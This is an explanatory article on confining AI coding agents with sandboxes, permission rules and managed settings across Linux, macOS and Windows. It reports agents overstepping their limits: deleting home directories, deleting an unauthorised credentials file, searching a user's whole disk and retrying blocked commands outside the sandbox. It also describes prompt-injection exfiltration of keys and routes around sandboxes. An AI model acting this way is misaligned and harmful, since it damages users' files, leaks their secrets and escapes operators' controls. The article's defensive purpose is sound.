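# Confined execution runners for AI agents: limits on files, credentials, network and resources, and their cost in speed

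## What is a confined execution runner?

A confined execution runner is a program that executes commands for an AI agent and limits what those commands can read, change, connect to and use up. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next one. The best-known examples are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which run commands to install packages, delete unneeded files and test the software they write.

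The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, sends it instructions, picks out any request for an action, and returns the result. The runner is the part of the harness, or sometimes a separate service, that executes the requested command. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and divides every harness into the same seven parts. One part decides which commands can run, which need approval and which are forbidden, and it isolates the ones that run. The size of this part varies widely. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, it only limits the cost and the number of steps. In Codex, it includes written rules, a second model that reviews requests, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. A sandbox is the restricted environment in which a runner executes a command and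 everything that command starts.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer opens a project directory, the agent's workspace, and types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Anthropic describes how such a session might go in Claude Code. The model first requests to run `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project. The harness passes the command to the runner, which executes it. The output goes back to the model and shows three failures. The model then requests to read auth.ts and its test file, and next to edit auth.ts and run `npm test` again. This time all three tests pass. The model's last reply reports the fix and requests no action, which ends the loop.

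The model "only proposes a tool call", according to *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an account of OpenAI's hosted runner. It never executes anything itself. Ordinary software handles each proposed call before it reaches the machine and can block it.

In Codex, the proposal is a structured record. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists its main fields as the command, the directory to run it in, and a time limit in milliseconds. The harness appends the command's output to the conversation and queries the model again, so the model can base its next choice on the result. Xu and colleagues explain that OpenAI's hosted runner keeps only the beginning and end of very long output, and marks the gap, so that it doesn't crowd out everything else. When Claude Code denies a request, the model receives a rejection message in place of the output, and it usually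 tries something else or reports that it cannot proceed.

### What happens when a command runs

When the runner executes `npm test`, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own memory and the identity of a user. That process starts child processes to do the testing, and these can start children of their own. A child normally inherits its parent's user identity, and therefore its rights.

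A process can reach the disk or the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. The process makes a request, called a system call, to open a file, connect to an address or start another program. The kernel checks the call against the process's rights, then performs or refuses it. The kernel is a good place to enforce a limit because every program has to use system calls, whatever language it is written in.

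Processes also inherit environment variables, which are named values such as `HOME`, the location of the user's home directory. Developers often store passwords and access keys in these variables, where any program the agent starts may be able to read them. When a process ends, it returns an exit code, which is zero for success and another number for failure. The code reflects only the program's own criteria for success, so a command that deletes the wrong directory still exits with zero.

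The kernel's ordinary checks depend on which user makes a request, not on its purpose. Without further limits, `npm test` therefore has all the rights of the developer who started the agent. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains that Codex in that condition can do everything the user can do. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code much the same: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes actions unrelated to a failing test in auth.ts, such as reading the keys that open other servers, changing settings that take effect at the next login, and publishing code under the developer's name.

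### Three sources of harm

The plainest source of harm is a mistake. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code ran this clean-up command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command `rm -rf` deletes directories and their contents without asking for confirmation. The first three items in the command look like ordinary project directories. The last is shorthand for the user's home directory, so the user lost most of the files on the machine. Newer models still make similar mistakes. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The model tried to point `HOME` at a temporary directory but instead deleted the directory that `HOME` named. Most of these cases occurred with full access switched on, no sandbox, and no automatic review.

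An agent can also understand the task and still do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a directory of five files. Two belong to the project, two are rubbish, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The command `rm .env.old` looks like part of the tidying, and three of the four agents in the example deleted the file.

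Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as the directory of access keys. An action can be overeager even if the agent completes the task. The researchers ran Claude Code on pairs of prompts that differed only in a passage stating what the user consented to. It overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. They built the scenarios to contain traps, so these are not rates for everyday work. But users seldom write such a passage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness around it.

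In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a file, web page or tool result, and the model mistakes it for an instruction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a file that tells the agent to send `.env`, where projects commonly keep their secrets, to a web address "for validation". The agent might then propose `curl -d @.env` followed by that address, which looks like a setup check but sends the secrets to the attacker. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, attackers can hide such text in malicious repositories, proposed code changes, project histories and the instruction files that agents read.

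Hostile code can run without anyone deceiving the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, the standard command for building a Rust program. If one of the project's outside libraries is malicious, its build script can read the user's access keys and change the login settings. A person asked to approve the command sees only a request to build the program.

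Which source of harm deserves the most attention is unclear. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found wrong actions by the model in 130 of them, including 50 in which it widened the scope of the task. Prompt injection played a part in 21. Yet NVIDIA calls injection the primary threat, and Willison worries about it more than about accidents. The counts don't show which is the greater threat, because people notice and publicly report a wiped disk, while a stolen key may leave no trace. In the cases where the victim never found out, the report came from security researchers and typically concerned stolen credentials. An attacker also chooses the target, unlike a model that makes a mistake.

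The fourth entry on Anthropic's list is a model that pursues a goal of its own, which the company said it was not seeing in practice at the time. Anthropic's remedy in every case is to block the action. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, gives the general argument for this approach. Even a well-meaning model can do damage if nothing constrains its actions, and an attacker who takes control of the model gains nothing from an action that the execution layer blocks. A runner therefore doesn't need to determine why the model proposed a command.

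### Permission rules and sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it is running, whereas a permission rule determines whether the command may start. A lecture at UT Austin expresses this distinction as two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code checks a command against its permission rules before running it, based on the command's text. A rule can allow the command, refuse it, or send it to an approver, which is the person, rule set or model that decides whether it may run. Once the command is running, the operating system enforces the sandbox on its process and all child processes, even if the command does more than its name suggests.

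The table below shows how both controls treat the four commands above. The example sandbox allows writing only inside the workspace, blocks the network, and leaves most of the disk readable. Wiesen gives roughly these limits as the default for Codex on a user's own machine.

| Command | Permission rule | Sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | Can spot the home directory and ask | Saves everything outside the workspace; project files can still go |
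| `rm .env.old` | Sees one ordinary deletion | Allows it, since the file is in the workspace |
| `curl -d @.env` and an address | Can ask, if a rule covers `curl` | Blocks the connection |
| `cargo build` with a malicious library | Sees a routine build | Blocks the change to the login settings; the script can still read the keys but cannot send them |

Rules that forbid specific commands or tools fail because an agent can achieve the same effect in other ways. Zhong and colleagues point out that forbidding `rm` does not block `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`. Similarly, an agent that may not open a file with the harness's reading tool can often print it with a shell command. NVIDIA adds that once an approved command starts another program, the harness can neither see nor control what that program does. The sandbox catches these cases because it blocks the effect itself, whichever command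 or program causes it.

The second row of the table shows a case that a sandbox can't handle. A sandbox has no information about what the user asked for, so it can't distinguish a wanted deletion inside the workspace from an unwanted one. Either a person or program with access to the request has to judge the deletion, or there has to be a copy to restore. This is why products use both controls.

Asking a person to approve every command can lead to approval fatigue, where people stop reading what they approve after confirming one routine action after another. Some turn the prompts off altogether. A sandbox reduces the number of prompts, because a command that cannot do much harm does not need approval. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the Codex agent works without confirmation inside the sandbox's boundary and asks when it needs to cross it.

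A model can also approve requests in place of a person. For its own staff, OpenAI has a second agent review requests to leave the sandbox and lets it approve low-risk ones (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic went further in August 2026, replacing routine approval prompts on most of its plans with a model that screens each action (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* classes the screening model as a control on single actions and still recommends an isolation boundary around unattended work.

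### On the user's machine or in the cloud

A local runner is attractive because it works on the developer's own computer, with the developer's own files. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual desktop from Microsoft, partly because Codex has to work directly on the user's copy of the project with the user's own tools. But the developer's other files are on the same disk, so the sandbox has to restrict access to them.

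The confinement may also cover less than users expect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, but the harness's own file tools and any outside tool servers run directly on the machine. Bolin notes that Codex also leaves outside tools to enforce their own limits.

A cloud runner executes commands on a separate machine that the provider operates. Xu and colleagues describe a system that runs commands in a hosted container, an isolated environment with its own files. All outgoing traffic passes through an egress proxy, a program outside the container that allows or refuses each connection. The container holds only placeholders for passwords and keys, and the real values are added to a request on its way to an approved destination. Anthropic gives each cloud session a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, and keeps the user's GitHub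 token outside it.

On a cloud machine, a mistaken `rm -rf ~/` destroys a copy of the project but can't reach the developer's own home directory. Someone has to copy the code there, though, and set up the tools it needs. The agent can still damage anything it can reach over the network, such as a shared repository it has permission to push to. In both arrangements, the files the model reads go to the company that runs the model.

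### Four limits and three outcomes

Wherever it runs, a runner has four things to limit. For the failing test in auth.ts they might look like this:

- Files: the tests need the project and somewhere to put temporary files, and they have no use for the rest of the home directory.
- Credentials: they need no access keys at all, unless they call a real service.
- Network: they may need one site that supplies packages, or nothing.
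- Resources: they need some memory and perhaps a few minutes of processor time, and a test stuck in an endless loop would otherwise run until somebody noticed.

After each action, the task can continue, stop or recover. It usually continues, even after a failed test or a refusal, because the model can use information from either.

The agent stops when it finishes the work or hits a cap. Anthropic lets developers limit the number of passes through the loop, and a limit of two would have ended the session above before the edit. Developers can also cap spending, but Claude Code checks spending only after each reply arrives, so the last reply can push it over the cap. Repeated refusals can also stop an agent. According to Anthropic's account of auto mode, a person is brought in after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and the process ends if nobody is there to ask.

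Recovery means returning to an earlier saved state, called a snapshot. Claude Code saves each file before its editing tool changes it, so a user can undo a bad edit to auth.ts. Anthropic warns that these snapshots cannot retract a message or restore a remote database. Whether to allow actions that can't be undone this way has to be decided before the command runs.

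## What enforces the limits, and how can an operator tell they are in force?

A sandbox's limits hold only if the kernel blocks the system calls that would break them. Linux, macOS and Windows each require a different method for this, and every method depends on setup steps that can fail. If a step fails in Claude Code or GitLab's agent service, the agent keeps running without a sandbox by default.

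### What Linux does with a forbidden request

Many Linux sandboxes for coding agents rely on namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the directory tree, the list of running programs or the network. The kernel handles the process's requests using only that version. If the sandbox's directory tree leaves out `~/.ssh`, where developers keep the keys to other servers, opening a key there fails with "No such file or directory". If the tree includes the home directory as read-only, writing to it fails with "Read-only file system". If the sandbox's network has no link to the outside, the kernel has no route for an outside connection and returns "Network is unreachable".

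Setting up most namespaces takes administrator rights, but an ordinary user can create a user namespace, which gives them enough authority to set up the others. Bubblewrap (`bwrap`), a small open-source program, uses this to create several namespaces and run a command inside them.

Landlock, which Linux has included since kernel version 5.13, works on the real directory tree instead. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations to allow in each. The kernel then checks file requests from that process and its children against the list and rejects any it doesn't allow with "Permission denied". The process can tighten the list later but can't loosen it. Landlock doesn't need a user namespace, so it can work on systems that restrict those.

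Seccomp filters restrict system calls by type. The runner installs a short program that the kernel runs at each system call, and depending on the result the kernel performs the call, returns an error or kills the process. The filter can check the call's number and raw arguments but can't read a file path that an argument points to, so it can't allow one file and refuse another. It can, however, block a whole type of connection. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A network namespace alone doesn't block these sockets, because many of them are reached through paths in the file system. The program on the other end of a socket runs outside the sandbox with its own rights. Anthropic warns that allowing access to the socket of Docker, the common container software, in effect gives a command access to the whole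 machine.

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes Codex as using Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. By July 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex's source code used its own copy of bubblewrap and kept Landlock only as a fallback.

### A bubblewrap command, option by option

The bubblewrap options in Codex make the whole disk read-only, make chosen directories writable again, and isolate the network, users and process list. The command below runs the failing tests in auth.ts under the same restrictions for a developer named Ana, whose project is in `/home/ana/shop`.

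```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --dev /dev \
  --proc /proc \
  --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
  --unshare-user \
  --unshare-pid \
  --unshare-net \
  --new-session \
  --die-with-parent \
  -- npm test
```

| Option | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `--ro-bind / /` | Shows the command the host's whole directory tree in its usual place, read-only |
| `--dev /dev` | Replaces the host's device files with a minimal set |
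| `--proc /proc` | Supplies a fresh version of the directory in which Linux lists running processes |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | Provides an empty temporary directory in memory, which disappears when the command ends |
| `--bind` and the project path twice | Makes the real project directory writable, at the same path as before |
| `--unshare-user` | Creates the user namespace, so that the rest of the setup needs no administrator |
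| `--unshare-pid` | Gives the command its own list of processes, so it can't see or stop Ana's other programs |
| `--unshare-net` | Gives the command a network on which it can reach only itself |
| `--new-session` | Detaches the command from Ana's terminal session |
| `--die-with-parent` | Makes the kernel kill the command if the program that launched the sandbox dies |
| `-- npm test` | Marks the end of the options and names the command to run |

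Bubblewrap applies the directory options in order. If `--ro-bind / /` came after the line that makes the project directory writable, the read-only tree would cover that directory and the tests couldn't save anything.

With these options, a test can write its report into the project. A malicious library, like the one in the `cargo build` example, can't change Ana's login settings or contact its author's server. It can still read her keys in `~/.ssh`, because the first option leaves the entire disk readable. Adding `--tmpfs /home/ana/.ssh` would hide the keys behind an empty directory. The command also doesn't limit memory or processor time, which Linux handles through a separate facility called control groups.

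Many tasks need some network access, so Claude Code keeps the separate network namespace and adds a relay to an egress proxy outside it. Commands can then reach only approved sites.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Apple's Seatbelt comes with macOS. The runner writes a profile, a text file of rules that allow or deny operations on particular paths and connections, and passes it to the program `sandbox-exec` along with the command. The kernel then checks requests from the command and its child processes against the profile, and forbidden requests fail with the error "Operation not permitted".

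Like Landlock, Seatbelt leaves files in their usual places and blocks access to them. Its profile is also easy to change. Wiesen contrasts this with Windows, where changing what Codex may access can require slowly updating the permissions of many files.

Some rules have to stop a command from getting another program to act for it. On macOS, programs can send each other instructions called Apple Events. Claude Code's profile blocks them by default because a command that can send them can open applications outside the sandbox.

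### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Bubblewrap and Seatbelt let the agent use the tools already on the developer's machine, while a container uses tools packaged in a prepared image. Containers rely on the same Linux namespaces as Bubblewrap, but their directory tree comes from the image and includes the host's files only if somebody mounts them. Containers still share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can affect the host and every container on it.

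gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the two. This kernel is an ordinary program that receives the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, and it makes a much smaller set of requests to the host. The container still shares the host's kernel, but it no longer deals with it directly.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. The host runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the physical machine, and a command that takes over the guest's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Small virtual machines with few simulated devices, often called microVMs, start quickly enough for a single agent session. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product of this kind, in which the agent can become administrator of its own virtual machine and Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it. Each virtual machine also has its own copy of Docker's software,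 so the agent can build and start containers without touching the host's copy.

Even a virtual machine usually shares something with the host. Docker's product shares the current directory by default when a user starts an agent with its run command, and the agent's edits appear on the host at once. Programs inside the virtual machine can place text on the host's clipboard. They can also use the developer's SSH keys through the host to log in to other servers, although they can't copy the keys. Some tool servers that a user connects run on the host, outside the virtual machine. To know what a mistake could damage, an operator has to check for connections like these, because the kernel boundary doesn't cover them.

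Anthropic uses all three approaches. According to Willison (2026), its chat service Claude.ai runs code under gVisor, Claude Code uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the user's machine, and the desktop product Claude Cowork runs a full virtual machine.

Researchers have found flaws in several kinds of sandbox software and developers have fixed them, but Vaughan (2026) reports that two products kept using old versions of their sandbox engines for more than a year.

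### How OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows

Windows has no direct counterpart to bubblewrap or Seatbelt. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give the agent full access. He first considered three existing Windows features.

AppContainer, Windows' own application sandbox, offers a real boundary, but it suits applications that can declare in advance what they need. Codex can't do that because it runs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else a task needs.

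The disposable Windows Sandbox would have separated Codex from the user's real project. It is also missing from the Home edition of Windows, so many users couldn't have run it.

Integrity labels looked more promising, but they would have left the workspace open to other processes. Windows gives processes and files a trust level, and a process with a low level can't write to a file with a higher one. Codex could have run at the low level, with the workspace relabelled to match, but every other low-level process on the computer could then have written to the workspace too, including those given that level because they are risky.

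Wiesen's team therefore built its own design. The first version needed no administrator rights. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and each file has a list of what particular SIDs may do to it. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no person. Codex created one named `sandbox-write` and allowed it to write to the workspace and any other directories the user had listed. It explicitly denied that SID write access to a few places inside the workspace, such as `.git`, which stores the project's history and some automatic scripts.

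Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. A token is the object Windows uses to identify a process. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one SID on a second list attached to the token have the right to make the change. Codex put three SIDs on that list: `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and the built-in group Everyone.

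| Attempted write | Ana's own rights | SIDs on the second list | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| auth.ts in the workspace | Allow it | `sandbox-write` allows it | Succeeds |
| A letter in Ana's Documents folder | Allow it | None allows it | Fails |
| A settings file in `.git` | Allow it | `sandbox-write` has an explicit denial | Fails |
| A folder outside the workspace that is open to Everyone | Allow it | Everyone allows it | Succeeds |

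Wiesen doesn't discuss the case in the last row, but it follows from the rule. A folder that the computer's owner has opened to all users stays open to the agent. The second check applies only to writing, so the sandbox can read whatever Ana can read.

Restricting the network was harder because installing a Windows Firewall rule generally requires an administrator, so the first version used environment variables. It set `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tells many programs where to send their web traffic, to an address where nothing was listening. It replaced the command Git uses for SSH connections with one that fails immediately. It also put dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp` where Windows would find them before the real ones.

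These measures stopped much ordinary traffic on Windows, but Wiesen calls them "advisory". A program could still reach the internet by ignoring the variables, starting the real `ssh` by its full path, or opening a connection itself. Hostile code would do so on purpose, and plenty of harmless software does it anyway. Claude Code sets similar variables on Linux, but there a program that ignores them has no route to the network and fails.

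Only the firewall could close this gap, but its rules select traffic by user or by program, not by the invented SID on a process's second list. A rule for `codex.exe` would have missed Git and Python, which the agent starts as separate programs. A rule for `python.exe` would have cut off network access for every Python program on the computer, and a rule for Ana would have cut it off for everything she ran. Blocking particular ports or addresses wouldn't have helped either, since the aim was to block all outgoing traffic from one group of processes.

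The sandboxed commands therefore needed their own user identity, and the team gave up on avoiding administrator rights. Codex now creates two local accounts during setup. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but not from `CodexSandboxOnline`. The write-restricted token works as before, but it now belongs to one of these accounts.

One Windows user can't normally read another's profile directory, so setup has to give the new accounts read access to Ana's files and to common program directories. This can take a while and continues in the background. Codex also has to encrypt the accounts' passwords and store them where the accounts can't read them.

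On Windows, `codex.exe`, running as Ana, couldn't reliably launch a process with a restricted token for another user. Codex therefore starts a small helper program as the sandbox user. The helper creates a restricted copy of its own token and uses it to launch the command.

### What current products do by default

Barbaste and colleagues recorded how each of their eleven coding agents isolated commands in July 2026.

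| Approach in July 2026 | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Built-in operating-system sandbox | Codex, Gemini CLI; Claude Code as an option |
| Container or other separate environment | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent; Hermes, with a choice of six environments |
| Rules and approval requests, with no sandbox | Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, OpenClaw |
| No sandbox and few or no built-in checks | Aider, Pi |

Hermes has one of the largest code bases of the eleven but no operating-system isolation of its own. When it runs commands directly on the user's machine, it relies on text patterns to catch dangerous ones. A few of these patterns apply even after the user has switched approvals off. Pi deliberately has no sandbox because, according to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

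Current documentation for the two best-known agents, Codex and Claude Code, agrees with the July findings. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that network access is off by default. Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, is off until someone turns it on. Anthropic supports it on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows), but Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows itself.

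Google's users can't settle the question from the table. Barbaste and colleagues note that Google ended Gemini CLI for its consumer plans in June 2026 and moved to a closed-source successor, which outsiders can't examine in the same way.

Newer products often combine the same mechanisms. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* lists `sandbox-exec` for macOS, bubblewrap for Linux and restricted tokens for Windows, and labels the feature experimental. Even if a product's documentation lists the right mechanism, it may be switched off or unable to start on a particular machine.

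### When the sandbox can't start

When a runner can't apply a protection, it can either run the command anyway, which is called failing open, or refuse to run it, which is called failing closed. Failing open keeps people working, but they may not notice that the protection is missing, because the agent behaves the same with or without the sandbox.

GitLab runs its agent tasks, called flows, as automated jobs on a server. It wraps them in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox also uses. The package needs permission to create namespaces, which many servers don't allow. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, a flow without that permission still runs, but the job log records that the runtime can't create a sandbox and is "running command directly without sandbox".

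An administrator's list of permitted sites for these flows has no effect on an unsandboxed job, which can reach anything the server can reach. The settings page shows the same list whether or not the job is sandboxed.

GitLab has since added an option to fail closed, a checkbox labelled "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". With it on, a job stops with an error if the sandbox is unavailable, and individual projects can't switch the option off. GitLab acknowledges that the option can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image or setup script, because it checks for a command named `srt` and those projects decide which program has that name. GitLab also recommends a firewall on the server, which limits the job's network access whether or not the sandbox starts.

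Strict enforcement can also stop legitimate work. On 3 June 2026, a change to GitLab's default agent configuration required a type of connection that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records that new projects and those on the default settings couldn't start flows while the sandbox was active. Projects with their own agent setup were unaffected. An incident like this gives people a reason to turn the sandbox off, and a setting that fails open would turn it off automatically.

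In the same product, GitLab chose the opposite default for the rules that determine which tools an agent may use. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the agent gets no tools if the service that looks up these rules keeps failing.

By default, Claude Code also fails open, running commands without the sandbox if a required package is missing or the system is unsupported. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit at startup instead.

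This is likely to happen on Ubuntu, where the default security policy has stopped bubblewrap from creating user namespaces since version 24.04. Anthropic's fix is a rule that exempts only bubblewrap. OpenAI's Codex page gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, which is quicker but removes a protection unrelated to Codex. Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing or if Codex's built-in substitute can't create the namespace.

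Containers cause a similar problem because Bubblewrap often can't create a new `/proc` inside one. Claude Code therefore has a weaker mode that reuses the container's `/proc`. Anthropic advises using this mode only if the container provides enough isolation on its own.

### Commands that leave a working sandbox

A sandbox can start correctly and still not cover every command. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside. In manual mode, a person sees a request labelled "unsandboxed", but in the mode that skips permission checks, the second attempt runs without any request.

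An older permission rule can have the same effect. Suppose Ana once allowed all `curl` commands so that Claude Code would stop asking about downloads. That rule also approves an unsandboxed retry, so a `curl` command that the sandbox blocked can run again with full access without prompting her.

Operators can also exempt commands that don't work in the sandbox, such as Docker's. This is riskier when an exempt command reads its instructions from the workspace, because the agent can edit those instructions and then run the command outside the sandbox.

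### Settings that an administrator enforces

A company can't rely on each developer to find these options. Claude Code accepts managed settings, which an administrator delivers through the company's device-management system or from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic gives this example:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
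}
```

The first setting turns the sandbox on. The second prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable, and the third removes the model's option to retry a command outside the sandbox. This configuration stops Claude Code from starting on Windows, so a company that uses several operating systems has to apply it selectively or move its Windows users to WSL2.

A developer can't override a managed true-or-false setting. But Claude Code merges list entries from several sources, so a developer can add a directory to the company's list of readable directories unless the administrator has locked it. The list of exempt commands has no such lock, so a developer can add to it in personal settings.

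A project's files can also contain settings, which are riskier because a developer may have downloaded the project from a stranger. From version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores any of these settings that would loosen a sandbox the administrator requires, including exemptions. The configuration above is enough to turn on this protection.

OpenAI restricts its own staff's use of Codex in a similar way. Its published rules file permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes, so nobody can select full access. An administrator can set this kind of limit in one line, without listing everything a developer might try to change.

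### Logs and commands that should fail

Managed settings specify the limits a machine should apply. To check whether they were applied, an operator can start with the logs. GitLab puts a warning in the log of each job that runs without the sandbox, but the flow can still finish normally, and few people read the log of a successful job. An automatic search for the warning text would catch it more reliably.

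Developers who run an agent on their own machine need to see during the session whether the limits are in force. Apache Magpie, a project of the Apache Software Foundation, adds scripts to Claude Code that show the sandbox's state in the status line and warn when a command bypasses it. Its installation guide ends with a check that the setup "actually denies what it claims to".

The most direct evidence comes from attempting something forbidden. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create an empty file in the home directory. If the file appears, the sandbox isn't protecting that directory. A short set of tests for a typical configuration could look like this:

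| Command for the agent to run | Result if the limits are in force |
| --- | --- |
| `touch ./sandbox-probe` | Works, because the workspace is writable |
| `touch ~/sandbox-probe` | "Read-only file system" on Linux, "Operation not permitted" on macOS |
| `curl https://example.com` | A connection error, a refusal from the proxy, or a request for approval |
| `cat ~/private-test/fake-key` | An error, if the operator has blocked that directory |

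The agent has to run these commands itself. In Claude Code, a command that a person types at the session's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the sandbox's limits. If the agent offers to repeat a failed test without the sandbox, the operator should decline.

The first row checks that the sandbox can run commands at all, since one that can't would also pass the other three tests. The operator should also try the `curl` command in an ordinary terminal, where it ought to work, because without an internet connection it would fail under any settings. The last row uses a fake key because the output goes to the model, and a real key would leave the machine if the test failed.

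*Sandbox & approvals* (2025), from the Codex repository, documents `codex sandbox`, a command for testing the sandbox without a model, with versions for macOS and Linux. An operator can use it to check that the mechanism works on a machine, but not that a particular session is using it, because a user may have switched that session to full access.

Longer test suites look for less obvious gaps. *Verify the sandbox*, a guide to a bubblewrap setup for Claude Code, runs 18 checks against the live process, including whether namespaces are separate and directories that hold secrets are hidden. If all 18 pass, it then makes 10 attempts to break out or read protected information. ControlPlane, a security company, has released an open-source tool that reports what a sandbox lets through. It can skip large directories to save time, but the company warns that it may then miss sockets inside them.

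Operators need to repeat these tests after updating the system, the agent or the container image. An operating-system upgrade, for example, can remove something the sandbox depends on, as Ubuntu 24.04 did with user namespaces.

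## Which files should an agent be able to read and change?

When their sandboxes are on, Codex and Claude Code follow the same basic rule that commands can read almost the whole disk but write only in the workspace. This protects the developer's files outside the workspace from damage but doesn't keep them private. It also lets the agent change project files that other programs may later run with all the developer's permissions.

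### Broad reading, narrow writing

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the agent has broad read access because compilers, language runtimes and build tools depend on libraries, development kits and settings outside the project. An agent that could read only the workspace would fail at many ordinary tasks. For example, when Ana's agent runs `npm test`, the command starts Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and she may have installed Node anywhere on her disk.

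Writing is easier to restrict than reading, because most of an agent's changes belong in the project. But Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists `npm` among the tools that may need to write elsewhere, and recommends allowing writes to the specific directory instead of letting the tool run outside the sandbox. Wiesen points out that if the limits are too tight, the agent has to keep asking for approval.

The writable area can also be larger than one project. Codex counts temporary directories such as `/tmp` as part of the workspace. For its own staff, OpenAI adds `~/development`, so an agent working on one project there can change all the others. OpenAI recommends starting Codex in read-only mode in a folder without version control, where Git can't restore an earlier version of a file.

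### Secrets that stay readable

OpenAI acknowledges that broad read access also lets commands read files holding access keys. Those keys may then leak through any network access the task needs.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's cloud tools keep access keys, and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the network and on files can stop such an attack.

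Private files can also leave the machine without an attacker. In *Cursor agents should be restricted from access of files outside the project*, a post on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user describes asking an agent to fix compilation errors. The agent looked for similar code in the project and then searched the user's entire home directory. The user noticed only because macOS began showing permission prompts for personal folders. Everything the model reads leaves the machine, including the results of such a search.

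A simple improvement is to block the places where secrets are usually kept. GitLab lets its agents write to the working directory and `/tmp` but blocks them from reading `~/.ssh`. Build tools seldom need the SSH keys stored there, so blocking them breaks little. But a blocklist protects only the places someone thought to list. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to deny access to every file that matches `**/*.env`. That pattern covers `.env` but not `.env.old`, the file that three agents deleted in the example from Qu and colleagues. Codex's `deny` blocks both reading and writing, so denying access to `.env.old` by name would have prevented the deletion.

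Claude Code's own file tools run outside the sandbox, so, as Anthropic notes, the sandbox setting `denyRead` doesn't stop the Read tool. A permission rule that denies reading applies to both the Read tool and shell commands, because Claude Code adds the rule's paths to the sandbox's limits.

### Designs that hide the rest of the disk

A stricter policy blocks everything in the home directory and reopens what the work needs. Claude Code can do this with two settings, one that denies `~/` and one that allows `.`, the current project. The dot refers to the project only in the project's settings file. In Ana's personal settings it would refer to `~/.claude`, and her project would stay blocked.

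The German web development company makandra published a setup of this kind in *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*. The setup had to reopen at least ten paths for reading, including the folders for Node, a test browser and another project, and three more for writing. One of the readable folders holds the settings of GitLab's command-line tool, which can include an access token. The list of paths supports OpenAI's point about ordinary tools, and suggests that a team can work out such a list once and share it.

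Codex can limit file access through permission profiles, which are still in beta. A profile can deny the whole disk, then allow `:minimal`, a set of system paths that OpenAI chose because common tools need them. More specific rules override broader ones, so the workspace remains writable.

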